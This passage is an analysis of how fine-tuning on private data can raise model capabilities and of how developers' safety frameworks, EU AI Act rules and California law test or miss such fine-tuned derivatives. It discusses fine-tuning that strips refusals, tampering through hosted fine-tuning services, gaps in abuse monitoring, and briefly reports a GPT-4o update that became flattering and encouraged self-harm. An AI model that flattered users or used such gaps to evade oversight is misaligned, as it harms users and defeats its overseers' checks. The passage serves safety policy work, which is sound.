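The clearest negative result comes from medicine. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared seven language models that other teams had trained further on medical text, each with the exact model it came from. The study gave each model three solved examples before each question and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered ten language models and added questions about clinical notes.

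| Comparison | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, medical questions | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Ten models, questions about clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The medical models did worse more often than they did better, although their developers had usually claimed an improvement. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the test task didn't give the medical models a consistent advantage either. One possible cause, suggested by Thomson Reuters' experience, is that the developers didn't repair the skills that continued pretraining damaged.

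These results are a poor guide to private data, because the developers used public biomedical text, and the original models had probably already been trained on much of it. A hospital's own records could teach a model things that no public article contains, such as how its doctors abbreviate diagnoses or which treatments failed in its patients. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a hospital starting in late 2026 would have a far stronger base model. The study is still a useful warning about how to measure gains.

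### When private data raises performance

Private data is most likely to help when a task depends on facts or conventions missing from public text. Court opinions and statutes are mostly public, so a legal exam tests material that Qwen could have learned without Westlaw. The private parts of the archive include editors' notes and guidance for practitioners. Few public benchmarks test these directly, so they could understate what Thomson learned from the archive. A better test would use questions that can be answered only from the private documents and compare the model's scores before and after training.

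A stronger base model has less left to learn from fine-tuning, as GPT-4's success in finance suggests, but it may also make better use of the training data. The larger Thomson model gained 5.1 points on the legal average and the smaller one 2.5, although they started from almost the same score. The larger model's training also used nearly three times as much computing and included an extra stage of preference training, so its size may not be the reason it gained more. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that a model won't improve further because it already scores well.

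The choice of prompts can make a specialist model look better than its base model when it isn't. Suppose the base model scores 60 with one prompt and 66 with another, while the specialist scores 65 and 64 with the same two prompts. A developer who uses the first prompt for both models will report a five-point gain. If each model gets its best prompt, the specialist is one point behind. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts separately for each model. Thomson Reuters gave every model identical prompts, which can favour the model whose training best matches them. Some of Snowdon's surprising gains may have arisen this way.

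A deployer should also ask whether retrieval would have worked as well as training on the private data. The deep research tests come close to a direct comparison, because every model had the same search tools and private databases. On legal research, Qwen scored 87.3, Thomson scored 88.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 90.8. With only 53 legal questions, the difference between Qwen and Thomson could easily be noise. On tax research, Thomson beat Qwen by a more substantial 3.7 points but again finished behind Opus. A strong general model with access to the archive therefore did slightly better than a weaker model trained on it.

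Training made the model's reports more complete. Thomson's tax reports covered 75% of what the experts wanted, compared with 63% for Qwen's, and its legal reports covered 87%, compared with 82%. But in both fields, the cited sources supported a slightly smaller share of the claims. This suggests that training made the model more thorough at research but not more accurate. Access to retrieval doesn't by itself teach a model to keep looking for more documents.

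Better tools can matter more than training. Hron told Bronsdon (2026), in *Thomson 1*, that rebuilding the software around the company's legal assistant raised its accuracy on about 3,000 internal questions from roughly 25% to more than 70%. He credited the new tools and basic instructions, not the new model. The company's published tests show no capability gain from training close to this size. An evaluator without a deployer's software may therefore miss as much capability as one without its documents.

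### From legal work to dangerous capabilities

A five-point gain in law doesn't imply an equal gain in virology or hacking. Thomson became a much better legal agent, but its test results suggest that the training had little effect on neighbouring skills. In the company's tests, it scored less than two points higher than Qwen on graduate-level science questions. Its score on a test of fixing real software hardly changed, and its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, fell from 54.0 to 48.3.

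The method is more worrying than the model, because Chen and colleagues argue that it would work in other fields and for many institutions. If they are right, a biotechnology company could follow the same steps with its laboratory records, using its scientists to judge answers and its own software as a training environment. OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss failed at cyberattacks largely because it misjudged time and mishandled tools. Thomson's largest gain was in a similar skill, though within law. A security company might achieve a comparable gain in hacking, but nobody can predict its size from a legal benchmark.

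Average scores are also better suited to measuring commercial value than danger. A law firm benefits if a model gets slightly better at thousands of routine tasks, and an average captures that well. But an average can easily hide whether a biological model can get a novice past one or two difficult steps, and the danger may depend on that. The medical models' disappointing results therefore offer little reassurance. Exam questions also mostly test published knowledge, whereas the hardest parts of laboratory work may depend on experience that people rarely write down.

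Further training can also make a model more dangerous without adding capability. Thomson Reuters ran 4,190 prompts on harmful content and misuse. With reasoning on, Qwen handled 93.4% of them acceptably, Snowdon 74.8% and Thomson 91.2%. The first phase of training, which produced Snowdon, was meant to change the model's political answers, but it also seems to have weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests. Later training restored most of that resistance. A deployer that stopped at Snowdon would have had a model with roughly the same knowledge as Qwen and far fewer refusals. Evaluators can anticipate this part of the risk by testing a helpful-only version.

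Those prompts test which requests the model will carry out. None of the company's six evaluation areas tests how much Thomson could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. A large increase in that ability seems unlikely, given Thomson's training data and its scores in science and coding. That argument wouldn't hold for a model trained on virology records or reports of real intrusions.

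## What developers test before release

Thomson Reuters published no tests of how much Thomson could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so anyone worried about those dangers has to rely on the base model developer's tests. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-2.5, an earlier generation, has only a brief safety evaluation, according to Dombrowski and colleagues. In that evaluation, the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. This result describes how the released model tends to behave, but a company about to retrain the model needs to know what it can do. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that, by July 2025, DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

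### Open-weight releases

In May 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a systematic review of pre-release testing that covered 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation methods, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose approaches in proportion to those risks. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

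The one success is most likely gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues (Casper also worked on the RAND review) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be dangerous before release. If they are right, only one developer had published the kind of test most relevant to private data. Others may have run such tests without publishing them. A missing test also matters less for a small, weak model than for one near the frontier.

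Developers haven't made the weights hard to alter either. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared eight AI companies. It found no safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning (tamper-resistant safeguards) on any of the open-weight models it listed, which included gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

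An evaluation covers one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a model that passes its evaluation but has derivatives that would have failed, with no mechanism for testing those derivatives before people use them. Each further round of fine-tuning makes the deployed model differ more from the tested one. Public repositories already host millions of models, and a substantial share are altered versions of a fairly small number of originals.

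Several strong open-weight models have come out since the period RAND reviewed. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without security data was useful, but a worst-case test would have involved trying to train the security skill back into the released weights. Z.ai has since endorsed that kind of test in principle. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written with Concordia AI, calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release".

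Gaps in testing matter more as open-weight models improve. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index of cyber capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. It scored about as well as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. If the lag stays the same, people will be able to download and fine-tune a model with similar hacking ability about half a year after Astra's release.

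Government testing may not fill the gap. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the American government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. The exclusion seems to cover both American models and the Chinese models that many American start-ups build on. Deployers can customise open-weight models more freely than any others.

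### OpenAI's promise and its revision

OpenAI made the most ambitious public commitment on this subject and later narrowed it. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It would fine-tune the model for the danger in question and evaluate that version with and without safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company would be able to fine-tune the model.

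The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks testers to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, using its strongest settings, the best software available for running it as an agent, and a variant that almost never refuses. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of how to adapt the test to the attacker's access ("doing finetuning if the weights will be released"). In practice, the new wording turned fine-tuning from a standard part of testing into a step for particular kinds of release, though the list of changes describes it as more detail about elicitation.

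There is a reasonable case for this, because a fine-tuned version's score overstates what customers could do with a model they can't fine-tune. The 2025 framework also names "enabling finetuning" as a change that can trigger a new review of an existing model if the old assessment no longer fits. But that review concerns OpenAI's decision to offer fine-tuning, and it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that a customer later trains on records that didn't exist when the service opened.

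OpenAI's treatment of its own derivative models is harder to defend. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. (Distilling trains one model to imitate another, and quantising stores the weights less precisely.) This presumption is sensible for a quantised copy, which has learned nothing new, but whether it is sensible for a fine-tuned model depends on the data.

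Suppose a model scores 50 on a biology test with a warning line of 54, and training on laboratory records adds five points, as much as Thomson gained on its legal average. The tuned model now scores 55, which is over the line. Under the footnote, it needs no further measures unless someone already suspects the increase, and the obvious way to discover it is to run the test. OpenAI could avoid this problem by rerunning the automated tests after any substantial training on a sensitive subject, which would cost far less than a full evaluation.

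In the same framework, OpenAI promises to allow for the chance that its tests understate a model's capabilities, but it doesn't set a margin. A developer could treat a model as High once it scored within ten points of the threshold, to allow for fine-tuning by others. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the allowance covers the improvement a deployer might achieve.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. If a model stays below the tests' warning thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group can decide that no further action is needed. Deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies, may follow only if the group asks for it. If the automated tests use a model without specialist training, they could miss a latent capability, and the deeper work that would have found it might not happen.

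*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment by the newsletter AI Lab Watch, says the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The framework's wording on fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because "tailored depending on the level of expected access" lets OpenAI decide what level of access to expect.

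### Adler's criticism

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues that companies don't test the most important versions of their models, those specially trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. He argues that they underestimate the risks as a result. Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so. He also proposed intermediate improvements for companies unable or unwilling to do this testing.

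Adler's description of the commitment fits the 2023 framework better than the 2025 one. Since then, OpenAI has published one thorough example of such testing, its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. But OpenAI was about to release those weights, so the work also satisfied the narrower 2025 wording and doesn't settle Adler's doubt about closed models.

A commenter who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability testing in 2022 was surprised that task-specific fine-tuning still wasn't the norm. He had warned that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them, and colleagues had assured him that it would. The phrase is too strong for tests that find a danger, since a high score without fine-tuning is still informative. It makes more sense for low scores, because a developer that would otherwise have been cautious may release a model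 after a weak test finds nothing.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because users go on to build better tools around it. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. This matters for private data because a developer can test the specialist model its own staff are using, even though it can't test a hospital's future model.

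### What the 2026 system cards add

The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describe correcting for refusals and testing with tools such as web search. These methods can bring out some latent capability, but they don't add new knowledge, which a deployer's records could supply.

Anthropic has used fine-tuning in pre-release capability testing, on Claude 3. A company can therefore do some of this testing without promising to do it for every release, and it can stop without breaking a promise.

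The gpt-oss results give some support for testing models with refusals removed and tools added, but without fine-tuning on biology data, because that data improved results so little. Stronger models may gain more from it. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, so a higher score after fine-tuning couldn't change whether it meets that threshold. The model didn't exceed any of the warning lines for Critical, but a specialist version might come closer to them. OpenAI would therefore learn most from worst-case fine-tuning when testing for Critical capability.

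*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that companies and outside evaluators often test a model either before or after adding safeguards, but rarely both. A prospective deployer needs the pre-safeguard score more, because its own training may accidentally weaken the safeguards, as the first phase of Thomson's training apparently did. In that case, the post-safeguard score may not describe the model it deploys.

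### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Whether a closed model needs a fine-tuning test depends partly on whether customers can train it. The Future of Life Institute compared what three companies offered in November 2025.

| Company | Leading model in the comparison | Closed models that customers could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
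| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano by supervised fine-tuning, and o4-mini by reinforcement learning |

Google let customers fine-tune its leading model, while Anthropic and OpenAI restricted fine-tuning to older or smaller models. OpenAI's part of the table is now out of date, because the company has closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers and is winding it down. Amazon still lists Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, along with its own Nova models, which the comparison didn't cover.

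Offering only older models for fine-tuning reduces the risk, because a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 may end up with something less capable than the newest model, which anyone can use without fine-tuning. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks on which both were tested, for much the same reason. The argument is weaker in a narrow field where private records contain facts that no general model has learned, because an old model trained on those records might outperform a new one that wasn't.

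Hosted services also limit what customers can do to a model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the fine-tuning access they offer as generally very limited. Among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the model's weights. Outside researchers therefore can't easily run a worst-case test on a closed model if its developer hasn't done so.

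### Control after release

Developers' best reason for testing closed models less is that they keep control of them after release. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it turns out to be harmful. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after an update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a provider can also detect an attack through its hosted fine-tuning service.

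Detection isn't guaranteed, since Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have tampered with models through hosted fine-tuning services. Private data poses a different problem. A drug company's experimental records may contain nothing that looks malicious, and its scientists may never ask a suspicious question. A system that monitors for abuse would then have nothing to flag, even if the training had made the model much better at dangerous biology.

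Unlike outside evaluators, the host has both the customer's data and the finished model on its machines. It could rerun the original capability tests on the tuned model without showing the records to anyone else. A short automated check would probably be enough for a model trained on loan files, while a model trained on virology records would justify a longer one. Customers might object to the host inspecting their work, but the host would need to see only the model's scores, not the files.

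### Cost and release schedules

Worst-case fine-tuning is more burdensome than running a set of questions. *Science Policy Forum Paper* introduces a framework, written with help from the security company Irregular, for deciding when an evaluation is worth its burden. The paper counts computing, development effort and disruption to deployment as part of that burden. The framework also requires a test to be suitable for its purpose. A developer could reasonably doubt that a test using biology data it chose itself would reveal much about the effects of fine-tuning on a hospital's records.

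Thomson's final training run cost about $450,000, which gives a rough idea of the computing costs. One run of that size for each of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would cost about $1.35 million. Fine-tuning results can vary widely between runs, however, so a developer may need to repeat them. Trying three training methods on each subject, five times each, would take 45 runs and cost about $20 million at the same price. Most of those runs could be much smaller, and the developer could save the expensive ones for promising methods. The amount of data and expert time needed may be harder to reduce.

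Release schedules limit the time available for every kind of testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has therefore built a growing set of automated tests that can keep up, which it supplements with expert-led studies. Automated tests run quickly on a finished model, but worst-case fine-tuning takes longer because the developer must first collect data, train a new version and check that the training worked.

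Some of that work can happen before the model is finished, as it did with gpt-oss. A developer that kept its training data and software ready could start early on each new model, then repeat only the most informative runs at the end. The time available for testing would still depend on its competitors. In April 2025, Adler proposed in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, a minimum testing period for frontier models so that companies wouldn't fall behind by being careful.

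### The hazard of building the model

A successful worst-case test creates a dangerous model that a thief could use without having to train it. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the weights and deleting them after the test, but it has to keep them secure until then. A small open-weight developer may be less able to secure the weights than OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires security controls during development for models that reach High capability, and safeguards during development for those that reach Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them. For Critical models in biology, it called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate protections. Evaluators who raised a model's biology capabilities to Critical during testing would have made a model that the company was supposed to stop developing. This is an argument for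 having the protections ready before the test, but it also gives a company a reason to limit how far evaluators try to raise a model's capabilities.

Developers can't lawfully obtain some of the relevant data. OpenAI observes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, partly because the law restricts the information. A defence ministry could fine-tune a model on documents that the model's developer has no right to see, so only a government laboratory could run a realistic test.

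## When the law treats a fine-tuned model as a new model

If the original developer doesn't test a fine-tuned version of its model, the law could require the company that fine-tuned it to do so. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the main duties fall on a model's provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, answered this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules on these models and says it will follow its own interpretation.

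### The one-third test

In principle, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. On that principle alone, a short training run on virology records could make a laboratory a provider. In practice, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a proxy for such a change. A company normally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

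For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six covers about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to a model with 32 billion parameters.

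| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on a private archive | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |
| One-third threshold | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

The billion-token fine-tuning run would have to be 12,000 times longer to reach the one-third threshold. On an Nvidia H100 chip working at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the run takes about 110 chip-hours. At $3 to $6 an hour, that costs a few hundred dollars. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.3 million chip-hours and cost roughly $4 million to $8 million.

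The number of parameters cancels out when a company trains the whole model:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The test therefore depends on whether the company trained on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Few private archives are that large. Even ten times the 67 billion private tokens that Thomson Reuters used would fall far short of 12 trillion.

### When the original compute is unknown

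Some developers don't disclose how much compute they used. If a company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable. For other models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. The Commission normally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose.

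The second of these fixed thresholds can be far stricter than the ordinary test. A third of 10²³ is 3.3 × 10²² operations, which the 32-billion-parameter model would reach after about 174 billion tokens, compared with 12 trillion under the ordinary test. If a developer keeps its training details secret, customers who fine-tune its model could therefore count as providers after much less training.

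Thomson is a plausible case. Its continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, which would exceed a third of Qwen's original training only if Alibaba had used fewer than 600 billion. That is unlikely, since several much smaller models in the Commission's examples used between 12 and 36 trillion. But the final run took 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about 14 times the lower fixed threshold. Whether Thomson Reuters counts as a provider could therefore depend on how well it can estimate Alibaba's compute. It could also depend on whether Qwen has systemic risk, because the higher fixed threshold would then apply, and the run is well below it.

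### Hosted fine-tuning and internal use

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the European Commission leaves the question of who modified it to be settled case by case, though it says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test covers only downstream companies, so it doesn't apply if the host is the original developer and counts as the modifier. Anything the original provider does to its model after the main pretraining run is part of that model's lifecycle, and a provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess it throughout that lifecycle. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service could therefore be responsible for a customer's version, however short the training was.

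The rules can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that never sells its fine-tuned model might meet this condition, but it would become a provider only if it also exceeded the compute threshold.

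### What a new provider has to do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties are mostly paperwork and cover only the modification. The new provider must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A provider that publishes its modified model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or appoint a representative.

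None of these duties requires a test for dangerous capabilities. The public summary may be the most useful to evaluators, because it would describe the kind of records a company used without revealing the records themselves. But a company below the threshold doesn't have to publish one.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model is then presumed to have systemic risk too, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties after a significant modification as limited to documenting the changes, which is misleading for these models.

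A company can also turn a model that wasn't a systemic-risk model into one that is. If a model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another company adds 3 × 10²⁴, the addition is more than a third of the original compute. The original compute also counts towards the new model's total, which is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that the new model has systemic risk.

### Why the Commission chose compute

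The European Commission wanted a condition that was easy to check, because many companies have to work out whether they are providers. It thought listing every task a general-purpose model must perform was unworkable. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate from their hardware or from the formula above, with an allowed error of 30%. A Commission spokesperson also argued for simplicity, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

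The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models equally. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would let developers add less new data to a large model than to a small one. The Commission also expects a modification of this size to use a lot of data and change the model significantly. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. Its FAQ presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets most companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

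These are good reasons for a simple rule, but the rule is poorly suited to private data. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of loan files takes the same compute as fine-tuning on a billion tokens of virology records. To reach the one-third threshold, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed roughly 600 times as much biology text as they used to attack their filtered models. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To cover the billion-token run in the table, the Commission would have to set the threshold below 0.003%, which would also cover a huge number of harmless projects.

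The guidelines leave some room for judgement. The Commission calls the test "indicative" and says each case needs its own assessment. For the 10²³ threshold, it adds that a model may, in exceptional cases, be classified differently because of what it can do. It gives no such exception for the one-third test, and it says in its FAQ that companies become providers specifically when they exceed a third. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model on a small, hazardous archive would have good reason to think it wasn't a provider.

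The rules for counting compute create another gap. When a company distils a parent model's abilities into another model, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. For models with systemic risk, it does have to count the compute spent generating private synthetic data, including examples it discards, so if it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Even so, a company could transfer skills from a model trained with a great deal of compute while counting only a small part of the compute that produced them.

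### How much cheap improvements were worth

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how badly training compute understates later improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tool use, and fine-tuning on generated data. To compare them, they estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain:

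CEG = C* / C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C* is the compute needed to reach the improved score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a gain of 5 would mean using at most 6.9 × 10²² operations to get the performance of a model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁵. That much training compute is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the fine-tuning itself would use only a thirty-third of the compute that the one-third test requires.

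The study by Davidson and colleagues is now historical, but it undermines the assumption that a modification needs a large share of the original compute to change a model significantly. It doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a model five times as capable. The estimates came from published scores rather than new experiments, and each gain applied to a particular benchmark. Many of the techniques involved no fine-tuning, and developers now build some of them into their models before release. The study also didn't measure the effect of private data.

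### What original providers promise to test

The Commission justifies the duties on larger modifiers partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider is expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes. How it should do so is left to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs said they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

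Companies that sign the chapter promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The chapter gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do this, along with better prompts, tools and more computing at run time. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios they consider. Their elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including the tools and software that customers are likely to connect to it.

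This is stronger than OpenAI's 2025 framework in one way, because the Code doesn't reserve fine-tuning for models whose weights will be released. But fine-tuning is only an example, and a company could argue that other methods were enough. The Code also doesn't mention matching the data that customers hold. A thorough developer might read "expected use context" to include customers' fine-tuning data, especially if it sells a fine-tuning service, but the Code's examples are software and tools.

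Other parts of the chapter cover some of this gap. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment but, like OpenAI's framework, doesn't specify how large it should be. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks to a degree that suits how the model is released, and developers must test this. Those tests cover the loss of refusals but not the effect of new data.

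Developers also have to describe their elicitation in a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain what conditions would invalidate their reasons for considering a model safe. A developer could list fine-tuning on a large archive of virology records as one such condition, and would then have to update its report if the condition were met. It must also update the report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities. When the developer makes such a change itself, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the new version.

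The developer first has to find out about changes made elsewhere. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, among other measures. This might reveal a model that a start-up had published, but is unlikely to reveal one running inside a hospital. The Code also allows evaluators to use substitute tests for classified material, but it would still be hard to predict from outside how fine-tuning on a ministry's classified archive would affect a model.

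### When a change of purpose matters more than compute

The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems, meaning products built around a model. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it or by giving an existing system a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for screening job applicants. The retailer then adds employees' performance reviews, attendance records and a way to analyse videos, and uses the system to decide on promotions. If the original assessment didn't account for these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, regardless of how much compute they required.

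In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses prompts to make a general-purpose system filter and rank CVs, without training the model further. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Retraining a hiring system on the latest year of applications is a less clear-cut case, even though it could change how the system treats different groups.

This rule fits private data better than the one-third test, because authorities can consider what a company added and what it plans to do. But it covers listed uses, such as hiring and education, and safety-related parts of regulated products. A law firm's AI research assistant may fall outside it, and the rule isn't designed to detect whether a model has become better at making weapons.

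### Changes since July 2025

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, gave deployers more time to comply with the high-risk rules, which now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes these and other amendments but mentions no change to the one-third test. The law firm dates the European Commission's *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) to 2026, but the Commission's page gives July 18, 2025.

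Enforcement has changed more than the test. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order their recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their heavier duties. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

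### California's two approaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

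SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute toward its threshold. This prevents a developer from avoiding the law by dividing its training into stages, but it probably has little effect on deployers who fine-tune someone else's model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and a hospital that adds 10²⁰ operations to another company's frontier model doesn't appear to qualify. Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified version of their own model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide what counts as substantial, so the law lets them choose the test.

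The vetoed bill SB 1047 went further. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was close to a third of the minimum for the original model, much like the EU's, but it was a fixed amount. Thomson's final training run cost about $450,000, less than a twentieth of the bill's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

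Below that threshold, a fine-tuned version would have been a derivative, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it. The developer couldn't have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as a biological weapons attack that killed many people. The developer would therefore have been responsible for METR's biology start-up, which the EU's test would probably miss, despite never having seen the start-up's data. That responsibility could have discouraged developers from publishing weights at all.

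Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

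## Proposals to audit customised models

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model stay below these compute thresholds, so they rarely have a legal duty to check whether the training added a dangerous capability. Audits of customised models would include this check regardless of how much compute the training used. There are concrete proposals for three approaches. The original developer could test the versions that others might make before releasing the model, deployers could test their own versions, or the host of a fine-tuning service could inspect each customer's job.

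### The developer tests the versions others could make

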